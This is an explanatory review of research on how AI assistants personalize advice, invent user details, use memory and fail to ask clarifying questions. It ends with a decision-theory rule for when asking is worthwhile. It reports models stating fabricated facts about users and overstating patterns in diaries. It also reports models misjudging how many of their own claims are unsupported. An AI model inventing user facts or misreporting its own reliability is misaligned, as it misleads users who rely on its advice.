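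With five facts in the question, safety scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still roughly a point below the scores the judge gave without a profile. Kempermann and colleagues call the effect of disclosure minimal, but it closed between half and three-fifths of the gap for questions about money and about a third for Claude's health advice. Some of this narrowing may reflect a better-informed judge rather than better advice, since the judge without a profile could now read the extra facts in the question.

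Disclosure has limits partly because any standard list of facts will leave something out. The 14 facts included religion and technical literacy but not immigration status, so the woman who feels stuck at work could supply all of them without mentioning her visa. Professionals also disagree about what matters. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their rankings scored 0.84 for managing debt but only 0.15 for habits such as drinking and gambling.

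Describing oneself to a model can even make its answer worse. Most models gave self-described experts less information about quitting smoking than they gave novices. Yousefi and Aiersilan counted how many of seven basic topics appeared in each reply, including nicotine replacement, prescription drugs and withdrawal symptoms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with an average of 4.17 topics for novices and 2.74 for experts. Only GPT-5.5 covered more topics for experts, and the difference was slight.

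One of these experts was a 40-year-old lung specialist who had smoked in secret for years. When he asked Claude Sonnet how to quit, its reply discussed the shame healthcare workers feel about smoking and covered only two of the seven topics. Both Claude models' replies to experts were about as long as those to novices, so brevity doesn't explain the gap.

A lung specialist surely knows which drugs help people quit, so skipping the basics may have been tactful, but he may never have considered taking one himself. One benefit for experts was that all six models were less likely to send them to a doctor or another authority.

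The experts and novices also differed in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not be the cause. The scoring checked only for certain words, not the quality of the reply. Yousefi and Aiersilan also tried a prompt listing core facts that every user should receive. On the questions that didn't involve pregnancy, the prompt raised Claude Sonnet's average number of topics from 3.71 to 5.08 but lowered Grok 4.3's from 6.14 to 5.53.

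### Details the user never gave

An assistant that guesses a doctor needs no reminder about nicotine patches is inferring something he never confirmed. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often assistants state such inferences as facts. They invented 150 people and gave 12 models three facts about each. One was a software engineer at a Seattle startup who had gone rock climbing at the weekend and whose cat had knocked over a cup of coffee. The models were told to be "specific and personalized" and carried out six personal tasks for each person.

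Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about these people from the replies and sorted them into four classes. A "grounded" claim repeats something the person said. A "reasonable" claim makes one common-sense inference, such as that someone who has watched anime until 4 a.m. might be a night owl. A "stereotype" assumes that what is typical of a group is true of the person, such as that a software engineer has a modern, functional apartment. A "fabricated" claim has no support, such as that the climber wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure.

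Sun and colleagues count stereotypes and fabrications as unsupported. By this measure, between 35 and 49 percent of each model's claims were unsupported, with an average of 41.6 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the highest, but the rate varied more by task than by model. A human who independently labelled 400 of the claims agreed with the judge 95 percent of the time about whether a claim was supported.

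| Task | Claims that repeat a given fact | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15% | 58% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12% | 48% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22% | 40% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 26% | 39% |
| Write a dating profile | 34% | 29% |
| Choose a $100 birthday gift | 40% | 27% |

These tasks almost force a model to make things up. It can't write a convincing letter of recommendation from a rock-climbing trip and a spilled coffee without inventing details. A user who asks an assistant what it thinks her home looks like is asking for a guess and will take the answer as one. The scoring was also strict. If the user asked for a weekend itinerary, the claim that she was planning a weekend trip could count as unsupported. The judge was also supposed to ignore whether a guess happened to be right, so an unsupported claim can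 be true. The rates therefore don't measure how often assistants invent facts when someone asks for advice about a job or a marriage.

Models made fewer unsupported claims about people who defied a stereotype, such as a kindergarten teacher who knits and can lift 500 pounds, than about people who matched one. The rates were 37.0 and 44.8 percent, and all 12 models showed this gap. A cold reader would also find it harder to make guesses about someone whose details don't match any familiar type.

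Many of the fabrications are close to Barnum statements. The invented homes had "warm lighting, comfortable seating, a few plants", which would fit many homes. But an invented sister or a made-up diagnosis would be false of most people and could lead to bad advice. Sun and colleagues didn't estimate how common each claimed attribute was, so their figures don't separate these specific fabrications from the generic ones.

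The models were much more careful when Sun and colleagues asked them to list what they could infer about a person and give their reasons. The judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of these inferences incorrect. "Incorrect" isn't quite the same as "unsupported", but the gap between the two rates is large enough to suggest that models invent details mostly because the task seems to require them.

A model's own count of its unsupported claims is a poor basis for comparing it with other models. Qwen3-8B classed 13 percent of its claims as unsupported, while the judge put the figure at 49 percent. Kimi K2.5 classed 58 percent of its claims as unsupported, and the judge 43 percent. Across the 12 models, those that classed the fewest of their claims as unsupported tended to have the most by the judge's count, though with so few models this could be chance.

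Users may not notice false details either. In the study of the cancer diary app, 19 users rated how well its advice matched their situation, giving it an average of 3.90 out of 5. Two developers checked 66 claims about users' diaries, taken from ten replies, and found that about one in five didn't match the entries. Most of these errors overstated a pattern, for instance by ignoring days that didn't fit it. Ng and colleagues found no sign of such errors in the users' ratings or comments.

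The study was small, and these users may not have rated the ten replies. But the result is plausible, because few people remember their sleep and mood well enough to check a claim about the past three weeks. Someone without a cat would notice at once if an assistant said she had one, but false claims about patterns in her life are harder to catch and are also the most likely to sound insightful.

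### What memory adds

Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, found that giving the assistant a memory reduces one of these failures and increases the other, even though it should reduce both if missing facts cause them. The name comes from the television series *Severance*, whose characters remember nothing of their outside lives while at work.

The researchers invented ten people aged 22 to 67 and wrote 30 questions, such as how to start training for a marathon and whether to move on after seven years in a job. For each question, they listed two or three facts that would change the decision and three to five others that a good answer should use or ask about. Under each set of instructions, five models answered every question for every person, which produced 300 replies per model. The main judge, GPT-5.2, had the person's full profile and the lists of relevant facts.

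With the plain instructions, the models received only the question. With memory, they also received a short summary of the person's age, situation, roles and main health information, and an instruction to use it. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for plain instructions and the figure after it is for memory.

| Model | Replies with an invented fact | Gaps mentioned per reply | Replies with harmful advice |
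|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% → 3.7% | 2.55 → 2.18 | 4.7% → 2.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3% → 4.7% | 1.76 → 1.09 | 19.0% → 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.0% → 8.3% | 1.97 → 1.54 | 16.3% → 10.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.3% → 4.3% | 2.01 → 1.55 | 17.0% → 9.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% → 11.7% | 1.75 → 1.66 | 14.3% → 11.7% |

With memory, every model invented more facts about the user and mentioned fewer gaps in its information. Litvak and Liu conclude that memory makes models overconfident. But every model also gave less harmful advice, and the judge rated the replies an average of 0.45 points more useful on a five-point scale, so most users would probably accept the trade-off.

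Some of the apparent overconfidence also has innocent explanations. When the memory already contains a fact, the model has one less gap to mention. A reply that says nothing personal can't contain an invented personal fact, which helps explain the near-zero rates of invention without memory. Those rates also depend on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4, which scored all the replies a second time, found invented facts in 8 to 11 percent of replies without memory and 12 to 19 percent with it. Both judges found more invention with memory, but the second found a much smaller relative increase.

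A model can also have the crucial fact and fail to use it. One of the invented people is a 28-year-old immigrant who sometimes feels tightness in her chest, and the memory included this. When she asked how to start training for a marathon, Claude Sonnet 4 enthusiastically recommended the training as a way to relieve stress and didn't mention the tightness in her chest.

### A list of unknowns

Litvak and Liu's remedy is a form in the model's instructions with six headings: body, timeline, stakes, history, roles and inner life. Each heading is marked "unknown" unless the memory contains information for it. Litvak and Liu also instruct the model to consider what information is missing, name it briefly and ask whether it matters.

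The form roughly doubled the number of gaps the models mentioned, with or without memory. With memory, it also cut the share of replies containing an invented fact from 3.7–11.7 percent to 1.7–4.0 percent. Usefulness fell by about 0.2 points because the models asked questions when they could have given more advice.

The form seems to help every model, but by an amount that varies with the model and the judge. Litvak and Liu write that it reduced both harmful advice and sycophancy by more than half on all five models, but their own results contradict this. (They count a reply as sycophantic if it helps with the user's plan without raising any serious concern.) Without memory, Qwen3's rate of harmful advice fell by just over a quarter, from 14.3 to 10.3 percent, and Gemma's rate of sycophancy fell by slightly less than half. With memory, harmful advice more than halved only on Claude and DeepSeek.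 The second judge found that, without memory, harmful advice more than halved on Qwen3 but fell by only 40 percent on Gemma.

It is also unclear how much the form itself helped. Litvak and Liu say the form never instructs the model to behave more safely, but the instructions around it end by telling the model to optimise for the person's "long-term wellbeing". The plain instructions contain nothing similar.

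A follow-up test on Claude Sonnet 4 raises the same doubt. When Litvak and Liu replaced the six headings with meaningless labels such as "SLOT_1", the model still mentioned 5.64 gaps per reply, compared with 5.84 for the full form and 2.56 for the plain instructions. The choice of headings therefore hardly affected the number of gaps mentioned. If the version with meaningless labels kept the request to name what is unknown, that request may explain most of the increase over the plain instructions. The full form produced less harmful advice, but the difference was one reply in 300 against five.

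Litvak and Liu then tested whether the questions led to better advice. Another model picked out the questions in each of Claude Sonnet 4's replies, looked up the answers in the person's profile and added them to the instructions. Claude then answered the original question again. The table gives the usefulness of both answers, from 1 to 5.

| Instructions | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
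| Plain | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Form | 3.24 | 3.51 |
| Memory | 3.72 | 3.61 |
| Form and memory | 3.57 | 3.67 |

Answers improved only when Claude had the form, which suggests that the form led it to ask better questions. Litvak and Liu say this improvement more than makes up for the form's earlier disadvantage, because the form with memory overtook memory alone in the second round. But this happened partly because memory alone got worse. The most useful answers in the whole test were those Claude gave immediately, with memory and no form. The form's advantage was in safety, and it was small. With both form and memory, none of the second answers contained harmful advice, while memory alone had produced only about six harmful first answers in 300.

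New facts also gave Claude more chances to invent details. When it had the form but no memory, none of its first answers contained an invented fact, but 2.3 percent of its later answers did, after it had received replies to its questions.

### Memory and hot reading

An assistant with a memory can do something like hot reading, because it gathers facts about users without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved, using records that 80 people had requested from OpenAI and donated. ChatGPT had saved 96 percent of the memories without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests worded differently.

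*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same share, 95 percent of 7,051 memory updates, and contrasts it with OpenAI's assurance to users that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". But OpenAI's documentation also says that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

About half of the memories that Dash and colleagues examined contained psychological information. One was that the user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions. That would be true of a large share of people who ask for career advice, which makes it similar to the general statements in Forer's sketch.

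The comparison with hot reading partly fails because a hot reader's trick depends on the client never finding out where he got his facts, whereas ChatGPT's notes come from what the user typed. She can also read, correct or delete them, though this protects her only if she knows they exist.

A hot reader also needs accurate facts, because one bad mistake could expose him. An assistant's memory is less reliable. Dash and colleagues found that 84 percent of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said, while the other 16 percent were not. The assistant may later treat one of these guesses as something the user told it.

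A small pilot by Sun and colleagues shows how such guesses could build up. Models kept a profile of an invented person over eight rounds of conversation, and GPT-5.5's profiles grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125. One listed an "urban professional lifestyle", and the entry stayed even after the person described visiting a big city for the first time. The pilot covered only two people, and models were instructed to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them. Some models' profiles hardly grew.

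The biggest difference is the purpose of the facts. A hot reader uses them to impress the client, whatever she does next, while a family doctor reads a patient's notes before the appointment because they can change the treatment. If the assistant's memory includes the visa, it can answer the woman's nine-word prompt with advice that protects her right to stay. With only her job title and her love of hiking, it can suggest a job closer to the mountains and still tell her to resign first.

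## How often assistants ask for missing facts, and why they often do not

An assistant answering the woman who feels stuck at work has to notice that her prompt is vague, and then ask her for the missing facts or at least state what it assumes. A model that doesn't notice the vagueness needs better judgment, but different instructions may be enough for one that notices and answers anyway.

### Ambiguous trivia questions

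Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, had ten models answer 1,000 factual questions and, in a separate test, judge whether each question was ambiguous. The questions came from AmbigQA, which records the plausible readings of each question, and 575 of them were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

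Nine of the ten models labeled most of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. But when the models had to answer the same questions, none asked for clarification more than 5 percent of the time, and seven of the ten answered more than 95 percent of the time. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
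|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognize ambiguous questions but don't show it. The results for clear questions make that ability look weaker. Qwen labeled clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones, so its labels had little to do with whether a question was ambiguous. Even GPT-4.1, one of the best at telling the two apart, labeled about half of the clear questions ambiguous. If it had asked for clarification whenever it applied that label, it would have bothered many people who had already said enough. The instructions may have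 encouraged this by defining ambiguity broadly and telling the models to list the possible interpretations.

The scoring also had no category for a reply that covers every interpretation. A reply that names all three actresses handles the ambiguity better than a question about which version the user means, but Su and Cardie's scheme would count that reply as a plain answer.

GPT-5 nano, the small model that classified the replies, also labeled some of them inconsistently. It found an answer in 99.5 percent of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions, a clarifying question in 0.3 percent and a refusal in none, yet it classed only 91.7 percent as answers without a question or refusal. Errors of this size make the differences between models hard to trust. The main result still holds, because even by GPT-5 nano's strictest count, every model answered outright at least 80 percent of the time.

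All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and trivia questions are a poor substitute for requests for advice. "Who played Annie?" could refer to several productions, whereas "I feel stuck at work" has a fairly clear meaning but leaves out facts about the sender. Su and Cardie's closest example of a missing fact about the sender is a question about when *MasterChef Junior* starts in 2018, since the answer depends on whether the viewer is in the United States or Britain.

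Su and Cardie also compared the kinds of ambiguity that models and people identified. Models too often attributed the ambiguity to a name shared by several people or things, and too rarely to missing scope, such as whether a question about fighting in the First World War meant a continent or a single battle. Nobody has shown that the same is true of advice, but if it is, models may detect a word with two meanings more readily than a missing fact about the user's circumstances.

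### Vague requests for research

GPT-5.4, a newer model, asks more often, at least when a request is extremely vague. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested it as a deep research agent, a program that searches the web repeatedly and writes a long report. They also tested DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, two smaller models trained for this work.

Wen and colleagues studied what people leave out by collecting questions that three junior researchers had put to DR Tulu and then reworded until they got a satisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45 percent lacked scope, such as a place, period or population, 37 percent lacked a precise technical term, and 33 percent lacked a preference about the answer.

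The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmark tests. They sorted each agent's response by whether it asked the user a question, stated an assumption and carried on, or gave no indication that anything was missing. Another model did most of the sorting, and its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 192 responses. The table gives the range of results across the three tests when all three kinds of information were missing. The last column shows how much lower the answers scored than answers to the complete questions.

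| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% | 36–63% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% | 26–65% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% | 40–60% |

GPT-5.4 asked much less often when only the scope was missing, which is the omission most like leaving out the visa. It asked in 1.7 percent of cases on one benchmark and never on the other two. Neither of the other agents ever asked. Yet removing the scope lowered all three agents' scores by roughly a fifth on the benchmark with the most questions.

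One question asked about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the operation was left out of the question, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another question asked how methotrexate works against moderate-to-severe eczema. Removing the severity made no difference, because the answer covered severe cases anyway. So a missing detail doesn't necessarily change the decision, and an agent that asked about every omission would waste people's time.

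The score measures how well an answer meets the needs in the complete question, which the agent never saw, so an excellent answer to the broader question can score badly. Wen and colleagues reasonably used the score to measure the harm to a user who had a tonsillectomy patient in mind, but a lower score doesn't mean that the agents wrote worse reports.

The reports looked just as well researched when the questions were vague. Among the citations Wen and colleagues could check, the share that supported the agents' claims didn't change significantly. A doctor who checked the sources in the report on lung bleeding would find nothing unusual, so she would have to notice for herself that the report was about the wrong patients.

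In three of the four conditions, answers that stated assumptions lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of the missing facts. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents tend to notice only the worst omissions. If so, the questions on which they stated assumptions were harder to answer well to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. It also leaves out the main benefit, which is that users can correct the assumption. Users in the experiment had no chance to read it and reply.

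The agents' searches give some idea of how they filled the gaps. With vaguer questions, fewer of the search words came from the user, and more came from neither the user nor the documents the agents had found. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents relied more on what they had learned in training. Some of this shift is automatic, since a shorter question supplies fewer words, but we would also expect it if the agents were replacing the missing details with typical ones.

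### Health and personal advice

The pattern seems different when people ask for personal advice. In Litvak and Liu's experiment with invented users, five models mentioned about two missing facts per reply without special instructions. But mentioning a missing fact is easier than asking for it and waiting for an answer. "This depends on your finances" may not help someone much if she doesn't know which details of her finances matter.

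The context-seeking part of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, is the best-known test of whether a model recognises that important information is missing and asks for it. The whole benchmark has 5,000 scenarios in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. GPT-4.1 grades each reply on communication, following instructions, accuracy, understanding of context and completeness.

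OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians' own responses on this benchmark. The score combines everything the benchmark measures, so a model could do well by being accurate and thorough while seldom asking questions. Grading for completeness may even favour a model that answers immediately, unless the criteria for a scenario give credit for asking.

A successor, HealthBench Professional, tests models on tasks that clinicians bring to an assistant. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 outperforms doctors on it, even when the doctors have unlimited time and web access. But clinicians usually know which facts about a patient matter, so success with their requests is weak evidence that the model would draw out the same facts from a worried patient.

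### Why a model might answer instead of asking

A common explanation is that models are trained on people's ratings of single replies rather than whole conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general answer is worth 5 points to the woman who feels stuck. Asking what she would lose by resigning is worth only 2 points by itself, but it lets the assistant give an answer worth 9 in its next reply. A rater who compares the two first replies will choose the general answer. Many such comparisons train the assistant to ask less often.

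The rater also doesn't need the advice himself. He isn't at risk of losing a visa, so he can't see that the general answer would harm the user, and he may reasonably regard the assistant's question as a delay.

Su and Cardie favour an explanation of this kind, arguing that models learn to hide their awareness of ambiguity when showing it doesn't earn a high reward. This is plausible and fits the evidence that raters reward qualities other than usefulness, but it remains a conjecture because Su and Cardie didn't train a model or examine any ratings. To test it, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same prompts, rating only the first reply for one copy and the whole conversation for the other. Some methods for teaching models to ask questions take later turns into account.

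Benchmarks may discourage asking in a similar way. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of how people put health questions to chatbots, notes that medical benchmarks generally supply all the facts at the start, while patients often don't know which details matter. In one conversation, a patient asked how to reduce a lab value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done. A developer who tests a model only on complete cases won't discover that it fails to ask for facts like these.

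Wen and colleagues likewise say that developers usually train and test research agents on complete questions. Their results are weak evidence that this matters. DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 used the same search tools and framework, but DR Tulu, which had the specialised training, asked about vague questions no more than 1 percent of the time. The two models differ in many other ways, including size, so the training may not be the cause.

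A benchmark can also penalise an agent for asking a question. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, an agent that asked a question gave no answer, and nobody replied to it. Its response would presumably have scored close to zero, because it contained none of the information the judge was looking for. A developer who used this score to choose between agents would have a reason to prefer one that guessed. That would misuse the experiment, which was meant to measure the effect of vagueness, but many benchmarks score a single response in the same way.

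Research on health conversations suggests that users value being asked for context, which is evidence against the idea that assistants avoid questions because users dislike them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao et al., 2025) reports four studies at Google, with a total of 163 participants, on how people use language models for their own health questions. Participants valued an assistant that asked for context, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. The questions also brought out details that people might not volunteer or know to share. Based on these findings, the researchers built a "Wayfinding AI" that asks for context without prompting.

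People may be more patient with questions in a health study than elsewhere, because they expect a doctor to ask them before giving advice and have already set aside time to take part. Someone who types nine words about her job while waiting for a bus may want a quick answer. That doesn't mean users resent questions in general, especially questions whose answers could change the advice.

Of the reasons assistants don't ask for missing facts, the effect of retrieved documents has the most direct experimental support. Many assistants search for relevant text before they answer, and Su and Cardie imitated this by supplying Wikipedia passages with each question. With the passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on 0.3 percent of ambiguous questions, down from 2.3 percent, and Haiku did so on 2.4 percent, down from 4.9 percent. Su and Cardie think the passages suggest to the model that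 the question is answerable. For example, a passage about the 1982 film would answer "Who played Annie?", but the user may have meant a different version.

When the models only had to judge whether questions were ambiguous, the passages made six of them worse at recognising ambiguity and four better. GPT-4o, one of the six, recognised 80 percent of the ambiguous questions without the passages and 62 percent with them. Some of the drop in asking for clarification was desirable, because Haiku had been asking about clear questions slightly more often than about ambiguous ones. With the passages, it asked about only 0.5 percent of the clear ones, so its remaining requests were much more likely to concern ambiguous questions.

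It is not yet known whether search has the same effect on personal advice. A web search for "stuck at work" would find many articles on when to resign. They would give an assistant more to say, and might make the request look complete, but none would mention this woman's visa.

Sometimes an assistant doesn't ask for missing facts because the user has no way to reply. The version of DR Tulu that the junior researchers used treated each question as a new conversation, so they had to rewrite the whole question when an answer missed the point. In a product like this, a clarifying question is little better than a refusal. The agent would help more by choosing the most likely interpretation and stating it clearly.

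### What developers tell their models to do

Developers do allow assistants to ask for missing facts, even if assistants seldom do. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that the 2025 version listed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among its guidelines. Guidelines are the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, defaults that the context can override without an explicit request from the user.

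OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Vague prompts are a common example because they leave important details unspecified.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions of the Spec line by line. He reports that the new text tells the model to cover all the readings of an ambiguous request if it can, to check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse the request on reflection, and to seek clarification as needed. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

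An assistant can cover all the readings of "Who played Annie?", which has three or four answers. This works less well for "I feel stuck at work", since the assistant can't list every circumstance that might matter. It could still say that anyone whose right to stay in the country depends on their job should find a new sponsor before resigning. That would protect the woman even if the assistant asked her nothing, provided it thought to mention visas.

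Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for Claude, gives similar advice. The version published in January 2026 tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask for clarification when the request is genuinely ambiguous. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's document relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character.

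Phrases such as "as needed" and "genuinely ambiguous" leave the model to decide how much a missing fact matters. This may be unavoidable, because a rule that suited medical questions would be tiresome for someone choosing a birthday present. Good examples would help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

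Models also don't always follow their written instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models against an earlier version of the spec. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of tests and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent.

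We can learn little about clarifying questions from those figures. Guo and Wolfe spread 596 test prompts over 225 parts of the Spec, an average of fewer than three per part. They say the prompts give only a "low-resolution view" and that the scores don't reflect how important each part is or how often it comes up. A model could score 87 percent and still rarely ask clarifying questions when users most need them.

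The new Spec also addresses how a model should use facts it already has, in a subsection called "consider context carefully". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the subsection covers how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what someone wants. Mowshowitz says the model should adapt to this context without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the request, and should use the information silently or naturally when possible.

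But if the assistant uses a stored fact without saying so, the woman can't tell whether its advice takes her visa into account. She also can't correct the fact if she has since become a permanent resident and could now resign without risking her right to stay.

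## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

Instructions to ask questions "as needed" leave an assistant to decide whether a missing fact matters enough to ask about. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, offers a more exact rule. An assistant should ask if it expects the reply to improve its advice enough to justify the user's time and effort in answering.

### The value of a question

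The value of a question is the expected value of the best advice after the reply, minus the expected value of the best advice now. "Expected" means averaged over the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. In symbols:

value = Σ *p*(*y*) · max E[*U*(*a*) | *y*] − max E[*U*(*a*)]

Here *y* is a possible reply and *p*(*y*) its probability, *a* is a piece of advice, and *U*(*a*) is how well the user would do by following it. E is the expected value, "max" picks the advice with the highest expected value, and Σ sums over all possible replies. Decision theorists worked out this idea in the 1960s, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents. The agent asks a question if its value is greater than its cost.

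Suppose someone asks how to invest their savings. Of the people who ask this, 70 percent have no costly debt and 30 percent do, such as a credit card balance at 20 percent interest. The table gives invented values for two pieces of advice. (An index fund holds shares in many companies at once.)

| Advice | No costly debt (70%) | Costly debt (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy an index fund" | 10 | −10 | 4.0 |
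| "Repay debt first" | 2 | 10 | 4.4 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, its best answer is "Repay debt first", which is worth 4.4 on average, even though it is the worse advice for 70 percent of the people who get it. A truthful reply to the question would let the assistant give everyone advice worth 10. Asking therefore improves the advice by 10 − 4.4 = 5.6 on average. If reading and answering the question takes the user effort equivalent to 2, the net gain is 3.6.

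The result depends on how uncertain the assistant is. If only 5 percent of the people asking had costly debt, "Buy an index fund" would be worth 9 on average and asking the question would add only 1, which is less than the effort of answering it, counted here as 2. With these payoffs, the question is worth asking when between 10 and 75 percent of people have costly debt. Higher stakes also make the question more useful. If larger sums of money made every value in the table ten times larger and answering took the same effort, the question would be worth asking even if only 2 in 100 people had costly debt.

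Dong and colleagues contrast this rule with a common method in which a model asks a question whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold doesn't account for the stakes. Being 80 percent sure is enough to guess an animal in a parlour game but not to diagnose a disease. In their method, the model estimates how likely each possible situation is, predicts how the user would reply to several candidate questions, and calculates how much each reply would improve its decision. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

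The correct answers in those tasks had known values, but nobody knows what value to assign to a career. Still, a rough estimate is often enough. In the savings example, any guess between 10 and 75 percent for the share of people with debt would lead the assistant to the right decision about whether to ask.

Leaving aside the time and effort it takes, a question never has negative value for an ideal adviser, who can always ignore the reply. It has no value if every possible reply would lead to the same advice, even if the reply reveals a lot about the user. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about her but can't affect the choice, whereas asking whether she has to arrive by a certain time can. A question about her hobbies might make the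 conversation feel more personal, but it wouldn't help her choose a flight either.

A clarifying question may also be worthless because the assistant couldn't use the reply. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 one. Tang and colleagues argue that the question isn't ambiguous for a model that knows only one of these films, since it has no second answer to offer. This is right about answers but goes too far as a guide to behaviour, because the model could also reply "I don't know about that version", which is better than giving the wrong name. A model that knows only one answer can at least say which film it is talking about.

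### Giving both answers at once

The assistant could give a conditional answer instead of asking: "If you owe money at high interest, repay it first. If not, buy an index fund." This answer would be worth 10 if everyone followed the right branch, and the user wouldn't have to reply.

Some people will follow the wrong branch. Suppose 90 percent of each group follow the right one. People without debt then get 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 on average, and people with debt get 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Over both groups, the conditional answer is worth 0.7 × 9.2 + 0.3 × 8 = 8.84. Asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the conditional answer is better. Asking would be better if the deduction for it were less than 1.16, or if fewer than about 83 percent of people followed the right branch.

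This comparison favours asking because it assumes that everyone answers the question correctly, even though one person in ten picks the wrong branch. That might happen if people skim long answers but read short questions. But people may also pick the wrong branch because they don't know whether 9 percent counts as high interest, and then they would answer the question wrongly too. If all the mistakes were of this kind, asking would be worth only 8.84 − 2 = 6.84. The assistant could prevent many of them by asking for the interest rate, which the user can look up, and judging for itself whether it is high.

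Conditional answers become unwieldy as more facts matter. Each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, so three facts give 8 and five give 32. If a reader has a 90 percent chance of judging each fact about her situation correctly, independently of the others, her chance of finding the right branch is 73 percent with three facts and 59 percent with five. With five facts, an assistant that asks about one at a time needs at most five questions, and often fewer, because someone who owes money on a credit card, for example, may not need to say when she plans to retire.

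Many combinations call for the same advice, so a well-written answer needs fewer branches than there are combinations. But it still covers only the facts the assistant thought of, and an open question might bring out one it overlooked.

### Five ways to respond

When an assistant lacks a fact that would change the decision, it has at least five options. The table gives a possible reply to the savings question for each.

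| Response | Example | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | "Do you have any debt, and what interest do you pay on it?" | A wrong answer could do harm, and the user can wait |
| Answer, then ask | "Keep the money somewhere safe for now. Do you have any debt?" | Part of the advice is useful whatever the reply |
| State an assumption | "Assuming you have no costly debt, buy an index fund." | One situation is much the likeliest, and the user would notice a wrong assumption |
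| Give branches | "Repay any debt above 8 percent interest first. If you have none, buy an index fund." | Few facts matter, and users know them |
| Give general advice and label it | "I don't know your circumstances, but most people should clear expensive debt before investing." | Nearly everyone needs the same advice, or the user doesn't want to say more |

The more urgent the problem, the stronger the case for answering before asking questions. The assistant should immediately tell someone with sudden chest pain to call an ambulance, and can ask about her symptoms while she waits. The woman who feels stuck at work loses almost nothing if the assistant first asks what she would risk by resigning.

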